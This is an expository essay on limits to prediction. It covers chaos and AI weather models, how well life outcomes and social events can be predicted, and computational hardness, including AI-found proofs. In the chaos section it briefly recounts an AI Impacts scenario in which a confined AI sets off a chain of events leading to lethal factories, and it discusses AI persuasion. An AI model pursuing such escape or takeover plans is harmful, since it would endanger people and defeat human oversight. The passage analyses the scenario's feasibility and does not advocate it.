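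Vonich and Hakim replied that GraphCast's forecasts matched real weather, not a simulation, so small errors may affect large weather patterns less than physics-based models imply. Their next experiment weakened that argument. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters instead of the starting conditions. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. A close match therefore doesn't show that the adjusted starting conditions were more accurate. They now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on prediction, because the method may have overfitted, capturing quirks of one particular record.

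Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models forecast well for the same reason they lack the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without inheriting the errors that grow from them. The researchers tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on coarse data about the slow variables forecast them about seven times more accurately than models trained on everything. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time does so for only 2 days, but its small errors grow more realistically.

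So ignoring detail can lengthen a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past records alone would need about $10^{30}$ years of data, whereas today's models learn from about 40. That estimate assumed a much cruder method, searching the past for a close match to today's weather. The two-week limit has better support, but it rests on simulations, since nobody can yet measure the atmosphere precisely enough to test it directly.

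### From pinball to brains

Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, conclude from such cases that a provably chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because an agent that can't predict the system better can't use its predictions to plan better. They expect ample room for improvement in many other tasks, and they do not say that intelligence becomes useless.

Chaos may also limit prediction of the human brain, but this is much less certain. There is evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically, though they behave non-chaotically in other conditions. Nobody knows whether chaos dominates the brain as a whole, or whether it amplifies atomic-scale noise enough to affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, but only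 plausible that some human abilities depend on amplified atomic noise.

If they are right, a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the brain's activity was chaotic. A machine then couldn't rehearse a conversation on a simulated person and choose the words that worked. AI Impacts therefore considers it plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, though it had not made the obvious check of how well people can already brainwash one another. But a persuader doesn't need to know someone's exact thoughts, only which arguments are likely to work, and can change approach when the person objects. Experiments on AI persuasion test the limit more directly than any argument from chaos.

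AI Impacts takes the argument less far than some others do. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have suggested that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### Succeeding without long forecasts

Chaos is common, plans depend on predictions, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, but these facts alone don't show that a superintelligence would achieve little. People face the same limits and have still built power grids and landed spacecraft on the Moon. To show that a smarter agent would gain little, one would also have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. No one has established this, and it would be hard to defend without also ruling out most future human progress. None of this tells us how many regularities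 remain, but the recent gains in forecasting show that some were left even in a field that scientists had worked on intensively since the 1950s.

Heninger points out that good pinball players avoid having to predict the ball through its bounces. They catch it on a flipper and then hit it carefully up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This lets them score well even though nobody can predict the ball with much accuracy after 12 bounces. Intelligence can help find such a route if one exists, but the number of routes depends on the game. Heninger guesses that some ramps release extra balls because the designers wanted to bring the chaos back.

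Steering a chaotic system also takes much less foresight than forecasting it. The object that follows $x_{t+1} = x_t^2 - 1.9$ has a balance point near −0.966. It would stay there forever if it sat there exactly, but any small deviation nearly doubles every second. Suppose someone waits until the object comes close, then measures its position to within a millimetre each second and nudges it back. She can keep it within 2 mm of the balance point indefinitely, using nudges of less than 3 mm and never predicting more than a second ahead. If she left the object alone, she could forecast its position for only 49 seconds, even with atomic precision. In general, a controller needs to predict only a little further ahead than the time between corrections.

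Some systems don't even need watching. A pendulum balanced upside down on its pivot normally topples, because the slightest lean grows exponentially. If the pivot shakes up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays up. Near the top of each stroke the pivot accelerates downwards, which tips a leaning rod back towards the vertical. Near the bottom it accelerates upwards, which tips the rod further over. These pushes don't cancel, because the shaking makes the rod lean slightly more at the top of the stroke than at the bottom, and the push is stronger when the lean is greater. The average push is therefore towards the vertical. For a light rod with a weight at the end, it overcomes gravity when

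$$a^2\omega^2 > 2gl$$

where $a$ is the distance the pivot moves either side of its middle position, $\omega$ is the shaking frequency in radians per second, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the length of the rod. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes a second. The condition doesn't depend on which way the pendulum is leaning, so nobody has to measure or predict that, provided the lean is small. Fast shaking can also hold up a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, whose free swinging is chaotic.

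Controlling a chaotic system requires something that can act on it quickly and strongly enough, which is easy to arrange for a 20 cm rod and very hard for the atmosphere. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts notes that controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day as errors grew. Control also fails when an agent can act only once. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Chaos makes a plan like that hopeless, but it is a much smaller obstacle when the agent can see the results of its actions and correct its course.

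Averages often remain predictable when individual paths do not. Nobody can predict where the object in the example will be in an hour, but it will be somewhere between −2 and 2, and a long record shows how often it visits each part of that range. Insurers can do well with frequencies of this kind, although extra intelligence may add little, as with the wedding planner's rain records. In some chaotic systems, the frequencies themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even the statistics may be unpredictable. AI Impacts raises the possibility that human behaviour is like this, but makes no strong claim about it.

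## How well can individual lives and social events be predicted?

Heninger calculated how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted, but nobody has the equations to do this for a human life. Sociologists instead run experiments in which they give forecasters detailed records of thousands of people's pasts, withhold what happened next, and measure the forecasts' accuracy. Accuracy is usually low. Whether a more intelligent forecaster could do better depends on why accuracy is low, and the scores alone don't show the reason.

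### Three sources of error

Most of these studies use a score called R-squared, or $R^2$. It compares a forecast with the guess of someone who knows nothing about the individuals and predicts the same average for all of them:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast, and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the people whose outcomes the forecaster has already seen. A perfect forecast scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. A forecast can also score below 0, because researchers test it on new people, for whom it may do worse than guessing the average. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means the squared error is 19 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, but the typical error, its square root, is only 10 per cent smaller. If guessing the average typically misses pupils' exam marks by 10 points, this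 forecast typically misses by 9.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the squared error in two. Learning error is the distance between the forecast and the average outcome of everyone who looks the same on record. The rest is the irreducible error, the spread among those people. That spread has two possible causes, so it is worth splitting again. Let $X$ be what the forecaster knows about a person, $Z$ everything else that someone could have recorded by the time of the forecast, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ the forecast. Then

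$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y|X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X,Z]\,|\,X)\big]}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X,Z)\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

Chance here means anything that could not have been predicted from any record made beforehand, including events that follow exact laws but grow from causes too small to measure.

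Suppose exam marks have a variance of 100 and the best forecast has a mean squared error of 80, so that $R^2$ is 0.2. If all 80 comes from chance, nobody will ever do better. If instead 5 comes from chance, 5 from learning error and 70 from missing information, a few more survey questions might raise $R^2$ to as much as 0.9. Intelligence can't reduce chance, but it reduces learning error directly. It reduces missing information only if the forecaster can work out what to ask and has permission to ask it.

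### The Fragile Families Challenge

Around 2000, researchers began to follow thousands of families who had just had a child in large American cities, many of them with unmarried parents. They interviewed the mother and father at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and over the years also collected data from carers, teachers and the children, and through tests and home visits. In 2017 the study's organisers had collected data at age 15 but had not yet released them, which allowed them to run a prediction contest. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

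Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades, the child's grit, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine-learning methods designed purely for accurate prediction.

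The best entries reached an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an $R^2$ of 0.05, the typical error is 2.5 per cent smaller than if the average were predicted for everyone. The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, when the child was 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many others were less accurate.

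The teams used very different methods but made much the same forecasts. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining the entries did not substantially improve the forecasts. The size of an error depended mainly on the family and hardly at all on the method. Every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades and on families who went through an eviction or a layoff.

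Such agreement suggests that the teams were not held back by a lack of clever modelling. Learning error could still have been large, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and may have needed data on more.

The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested this by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. These results come from half of the families, because the team is keeping the other half for a final check.

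A few outcomes were far more predictable. The $R^2$ was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Elaborate modelling contributed little to this. A regression on the single best variable came within 0.01 of the chosen model's $R^2$ for the median outcome, and within 0.06 for the median outcome in the most predictable tenth. For height, the chosen model beat the one-variable regression by 0.29, but the advantage vanished when the researchers added a second variable to the regression, the child's height at age 9 relative to other children.

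Part of the prediction error comes from noise in how the outcomes are measured. Scales that combine several answers, such as a hardship index built from 11 questions, had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers. Even a forecaster who predicted the children's lives exactly would still make errors in predicting the survey answers, because of this noise.

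### What the interviews found

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families, choosing mostly children whose grades were much better or much worse than the winning model had predicted. They held 114 interviews, and the lead interviewer in each knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

Some of the prediction errors came from events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school from the family dining room and mostly did well, but in the term used to measure his grades he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his actual average was 1.75.

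Other surprises had causes that someone could have recorded in time. Lola's mother was dabbling in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. No variable captured this help, and Lola scored 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04. At 9, Hennessey described how she felt about her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey scored 1.25 against a forecast of 2.71. From that answer, the model could not distinguish her from other children who had chosen the same option.

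The interviewers looked for a few extra variables that would have greatly improved the forecasts for families in general, but found none. Each family seemed to need a different one. Each added variable supplies some missing information but makes learning harder. A model that includes the effects of 1,000 variables and of every pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. Data on more families would reduce learning error without supplying the missing information, while more variables might supply some of it but increase learning error.

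Stories that people tell afterwards are weaker evidence than forecasts, since almost any life includes something that seems to explain a bad school report. An event after age 9 also isn't always chance in the sense used here, because better records might have shown that some fathers were more likely than others to die. The interviews show that all three kinds of error are plausible, but not how large each one is.

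### Danish lives as sentences

National registers avoid the shortage of cases. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used records, dated to the day, of the health, work, income and addresses of Denmark's six million inhabitants from 2008 to 2015. They coded each person's record as a sequence of events, much like the sentences of a text, and used these sequences to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The model, life2vec, first learned to fill in hidden events and recognise events in the wrong order. It then learned to predict specific outcomes, such as whether someone would die in the next four years.

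Life2vec scored 0.41 for predicting deaths on a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, about 11 per cent better than the next best method. It also predicted answers to four personality questions better than an older kind of neural network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Savcisens and colleagues contrast these results with the Fragile Families Challenge and say that highly detailed data give a different picture of how predictable individuals are.

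Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* put life2vec's accuracy at more than 78 per cent. In the article, Matthew Salganik, the Princeton sociologist who ran the Fragile Families Challenge, pointed out that most middle-aged people survive any given few years, so guessing that everyone will live is already quite accurate. The 78 per cent is therefore not the share of all residents the model classified correctly. If, for example, 1 person in 100 died within four years and the model correctly classified 78 per cent of those who died and 78 per cent of the survivors, fewer than 4 in 100 of the people it predicted would die would actually do so. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on insurance risk, objected that life2vec sorts people into dead and not dead, whereas actuaries give each person a risk, which expresses the uncertainty.

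The results also aren't directly comparable with those of the Fragile Families Challenge. The Challenge predicted grades six years after the last record, while the other project predicted death within four years of it, and the two scored their forecasts differently. A fair comparison would test several methods on both kinds of data, using the same outcome.

### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. In the first phase, the researchers used a survey with 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. In the second, selected teams used registers covering nearly six million people, with about four million for training.

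The contest scored forecasts by F1, which combines recall (the share of actual births that were predicted) with precision (the share of predicted births that happened). The organisers also estimated the highest achievable score by simulation. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known exactly, and left to chance only how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies survived and whether contraception failed.

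| Forecast | Recall | Precision | F1 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, basic demographic facts only | 12% | 49% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Registers, best entry | 64% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 55% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Survey, best entry | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Simulated ceiling for the survey | 83–98% | 91% | 0.86–0.94 | |

These scores are much better than those for the American families, in large part because people had said whether and when they hoped to have a child. A regression on these answers alone beat 62 per cent of the survey entries. When the organisers removed the answers from the best model, its F1 fell to 0.65.

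A larger share of people had children in the survey than in the registers, which raises F1. After adjusting for this, the organisers found that the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model. The register model also made larger errors when both predicted outcomes for the same people. Training the register model on thousands of times as many cases raised its F1 only from 0.50 to 0.59, with little gain after the first 100,000.

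The contest also tested newer methods. One team trained a transformer on coded life sequences, as life2vec did, and scored 0.57. Another team rewrote the registers as short biographies and trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on them. It also scored 0.57, and the team attributed most of that score to a forecast from an ordinary decision-tree model, which it had inserted into each biography. The winner scored 0.59 using decision trees on about 100 hand-picked variables. For 21 per cent of the people in the test group who had a child, none of the five best register models predicted it.

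Language models have done better on a different task, predicting the next event in a person's life. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. It predicted the right type of event 61.6 per cent of the time, against 58.2 per cent for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, against 15.0 per cent for XGBoost. So what the model had learned from ordinary text about how lives usually go helped a good deal with timing. Language models may also help with messy records. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that turning registers into text avoids the difficulty older methods have with codes that are too numerous or inconsistent.

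Some of these events are easy to predict, though. For example, the end of military service nearly always follows its start. Guessing the next event on a list also differs from forecasting whether a particular event will happen within three years. LifeSentence has not taken part in a contest like the Dutch one, and the language model that did was small and could read only about three pages on each person. A much stronger model with the full record might do better, but nobody has tested this.

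### Songs, posts and wars

Events that depend on many people influencing one another may be even harder to predict, because that influence can amplify a small accident. Salganik had tested this earlier with an artificial music market, in an experiment published with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006. The same songs competed in separate markets that developed independently, and they fared differently from one market to another.

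A simple model shows how copying could do this. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Each song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so in two runs out of five, one song ends up with more than 80 per cent of the downloads.

Running the same history several times in parallel worlds separates chance from other kinds of error more cleanly than any contest can. In the model, a forecaster who knew everything about the songs could not predict which would win, but someone who watched the first downloads would do much better. If eight of the first ten visitors choose the same song, it has a 97 per cent chance of staying ahead in the long run.

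In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman, Sharma, Anderson and Watts asked how well anyone can predict the spread of online posts. Lundberg and colleagues cite their work as an example of a model that gives sharp bounds on predictability for a particular process. These bounds, like the simulated ceiling for births, are only as reliable as the assumptions about the process.

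Armed conflict is harder to study, because wars are rare and history can't be rerun. *Can we predict armed conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) compares the first nine years of published forecasts with what happened. Lundberg and colleagues count forecasts like these, published before the event, among the strongest evidence about what is predictable.

Forecasts of armed conflict are hard to score because in most places, most months bring no change. A forecaster who always predicts "no change" is usually right but misses the outbreaks that people most want to foresee. A low score reflects a mix of chance, a shortage of past wars to learn from, and missing information, since governments and rebels hide their plans.

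### Chance or missing records?

One interpretation of these results is that lives and social events are largely unpredictable in principle. The music market results support this, because identical songs still had different levels of success. The Fragile Families results are also consistent with it, as are the Dutch register models, which barely improved with data on more than 100,000 people. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, suggest that the modest accuracy of the Dutch forecasts may reflect how inherently unpredictable lives are.

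The other explanation is that surveys and registers leave out much of what matters, so better records would raise the scores. The Dutch contest provides the best evidence on this question, because its simulated ceiling estimates how much chance limits prediction. The best survey entry fell 0.24 short of a perfect F1. Chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception accounts for between 0.06 and 0.14 of that 0.24, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. For the registers, chance accounts for at most about three tenths of the shortfall. When the organisers gave the survey model the register model's forecasts as an extra variable, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source held information that the other lacked.

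The ceiling is uncertain. The simulation leaves out other accidents that affect whether people have children, such as losing a job or meeting a partner, so the true ceiling is probably lower. But the simulation also treats as chance some differences in fertility that medical tests might one day detect, which would raise the ceiling.

Neither interpretation fits every outcome. Outcomes that barely change, such as height or whether someone is married, are easy to predict from one or two facts. Which of several similar songs becomes a hit depends heavily on chance. Births are less predictable than height but more predictable than hit songs, and nobody has yet estimated how accurately school grades could be predicted.

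To separate the two readings, researchers could keep the people and the outcome fixed and add records in steps, starting with registers, then survey answers, then medical and genetic data. At each step they would need enough people for the learning curve to flatten, so that learning error was small. If the score kept rising, missing information had been limiting the predictions. If it stalled, the researchers could shorten the gap between the last record and the outcome. A jump in the score would then suggest that events during the gap, like the death of Bella's father, had limited the predictions. There is already some evidence of this in the Dutch data, where the best register model caught fewer of the births that came later in the three years, with the steepest fall in the first months. The organisers can repeat the contest with new groups of residents, and Lundberg and colleagues recommend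 studies that vary one feature of the task at a time.

A forecasting test can show that an outcome is predictable but not that it is unpredictable, because someone may later think of a better question to ask. Asking people whether they wanted a child improved the Dutch fertility forecasts more than millions of extra records did, and thinking of that question took knowledge of people. So far, more sophisticated analysis of a fixed set of records has usually gained little over a simple model, while choosing the right thing to record has sometimes gained a lot.

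As with a chaotic system, an agent that can correct its course may not need a forecast. The best model did not predict Charles's bad term, but his mother became concerned, banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

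## What do hard computational problems put out of reach?

Lives and pinballs are hard to predict because forecasters lack facts. Other problems stay hard even when the solver has every relevant fact, because working out the answer takes too many steps. Suppose a driver knows all the distances among a depot and 20 addresses, and wants the shortest round trip from the depot that visits every address. There are $20!/2$ possible routes, about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 39 years to check them all, and one more address would make the job take 21 times as long.

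In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. For each set of addresses, and each address in the set, the computer stores the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends at that address. It starts with single addresses and builds each larger set from the smaller ones, so it never returns to a bad beginning. This takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ addresses. At a billion steps a second, 20 addresses take under half a second instead of 39 years. But each further address more than doubles the number of steps, and 60 addresses would take about 130,000 years.

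Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The yes-or-no questions with such algorithms form the class P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. "Is there a round trip through these stops shorter than 100 km?" belongs to NP, because a checker only has to confirm that a proposed trip visits every stop and add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Finding a van's shortest round trip is NP-hard, and so are many timetabling and packing problems. A fast algorithm that always found the shortest trip could therefore also be used to break the codes that protect internet traffic.

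Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for this belief. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem and failed, which the post acknowledges is not mathematical evidence. The second, given more weight, is that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for everything in NP.

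### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a problem consists of $n$ yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund each of $n$ projects, and the only way to solve it is to try all $2^n$ combinations.

| Choices | Combinations | Time at a billion a second | Time at a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days | 19 minutes |
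| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 37 years | 13 days |
| 70 | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 37,000 years | 37 years |

When each added choice doubles the computing a problem requires, a thousand times more computing lets an agent handle about ten more choices, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The size of problem the agent can solve therefore grows as the logarithm of its computing power, much as the time over which a chaotic system can be predicted grows with the logarithm of measurement precision.

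A better method can help more than a faster computer. The Subset Sum problem asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target. A method from 1974 splits the numbers into two halves, lists every sum each half can make, sorts the lists and looks for a pair that adds up to the target. With 60 numbers, this means making two lists of about a billion sums each instead of checking a billion billion combinations. The method takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, so a given computer can handle problems twice as large as it could by checking every combination. Later progress was much smaller. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an algorithm from an OpenAI model that takes about $2^{0.49n}$ steps. For 100 numbers, that is half as many as the 1974 method takes, ignoring constant factors.

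### Worst cases, exact answers and large sizes

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, thinks these results should constrain claims about superintelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues that computational complexity is a better basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can and cannot do. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, considers it highly unlikely that complexity will keep AI weak. He thinks the argument that it will depends on many doubtful premises and leaves out extra resources, constant factors and the large effects that a small advantage in intelligence can have.

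NP-hardness theorems rule out less than their name suggests. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, points out that they exclude only a fast deterministic algorithm that solves every possible case. Letting the algorithm make random choices probably doesn't help much, but not requiring it to solve every case often does. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. This was possible because the points on a real chip are far from the worst case, though the Held–Karp method could never have done it.

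Another example is predicting how a chain of amino acids folds, which is NP-hard in simplified models. Yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Natural proteins have to fold quickly to be useful, so evolution has already removed most of the hardest cases. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had measured, while the NP-hardness result concerns algorithms given only the sequence.

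An agent can also settle for a good answer. For the van, if a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a computer can quickly find a round trip at most twice as long as the shortest one. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the stops. This network is no longer than the best round trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves a network that still connects every stop. Driving around the whole network uses each road twice, and skipping places already visited doesn't make the trip longer. Better methods usually come within a few per cent of the shortest length.

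These workarounds weaken the claim that hard problems stop an agent from achieving much, but they also lower the returns to intelligence on such problems. If ordinary software already finds routes within 2 per cent of the shortest, no amount of intelligence can save more than 2 per cent of the fuel by reordering the stops. Larger savings would have to come from changing the problem, such as by persuading customers to collect parcels from a locker.

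### How good can an approximation be?

The caveat of Genewein and colleagues, that approximate methods often do well with far less computation, applies to some problems more than others. For packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, a fast algorithm can come as close to the best answer as anyone likes. At the other extreme, for finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, it is NP-hard to guarantee much more than picking a single person would give.

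Max-Cut lies between them. An example is splitting a class into two groups to separate as many pairs of quarrelling pupils as possible. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half of these pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a better method. It gives each pupil an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions, then turns the arrows until those of quarrelling pupils point in directions as nearly opposite as possible, which computers can do quickly. A random flat cut through the centre then divides the arrows, and so the pupils, into two groups.

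If two arrows are at an angle $\theta$, the cut separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$. When it turns the arrows, the method gives the pair a score of $(1-\cos\theta)/2$. The total score is at least the number of pairs that the best split separates, because that split corresponds to arrows that point in just two opposite directions. The guarantee is therefore the smallest ratio of probability to score:

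$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878$$

The minimum occurs at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. For any class, the method separates on average at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible split.

For decades nobody could improve on this or prove that improvement was impossible. Johan Håstad showed that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 94 per cent, is NP-hard. In 2007 Subhash Khot and three colleagues lowered the limit to 87.8 per cent, but only by assuming Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems with many constraints for which even a poor approximation is extremely hard to find.

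In a unique game, each variable takes one of $k$ colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1 per cent can.

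In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture, along with a version certified by the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who noted that the release also included proofs of the best possible limits for Max-Cut and related problems that don't use unique games.

So if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 87.8 per cent of the pairs that a perfect split would separate in every class, however intelligent its designer. The limit is a modest one, since a perfect split would separate at most 14 per cent more pairs than the guarantee, and an agent may do much better than the guarantee on a particular class.

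### Which limits has anyone proved?

The Max-Cut limit depends on P and NP being different, but a few limits need no such assumption. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the number of steps needed to decide who wins a generalised form of chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof sets no limit on the ordinary board of 64 squares, where programs may already play almost perfectly.

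Other limits depend on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, and one of the most widely used has turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition lists up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$.

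In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released AI refutations of ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps and comes with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary proof in 18 pages. ETH is therefore false, but the improvement is minute at any size that matters. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, the exponent falls only to half of $n$ when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

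The algorithms' large constants limit their usefulness much further. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment when the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* and estimated that it would overtake the best known methods for general 3-SAT only at about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's could overtake those methods below about $2^{6000}$ variables. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm doesn't help with the van's route, because rewriting that problem as a 3-SAT formula creates too many variables.

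Many of the limits that researchers had derived from ETH survive in slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which excludes algorithms that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. For finding the shortest route through points on a flat map, ETH had excluded anything substantially better than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. SH excludes $2^{n^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ steps, which is almost the same limit. SH could also be false, but that would not by itself make hard problems easy.

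Linear programming shows that failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. A linear program finds the best plan, such as the most profitable mix of crops, when the profit and all the limits on land, labour and money are weighted sums. The simplex method has solved such problems quickly since 1947, although it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived cases. Later methods are fast in every case, but the number of arithmetic steps they need depends on how many digits the numbers have. For decades nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could avoid this dependence. In November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm found by an AI that does, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

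The security of codes is less certain than the difficulty of NP-hard problems. Much of the newest cryptography uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is hard. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, lists a proof that even approximate answers to this problem are hard to find as one of the important results OpenAI released that summer. But such a proof covers only the worst case, and a code has to be hard to break for almost every key, so cryptographers have to assume that typical cases are hard too.

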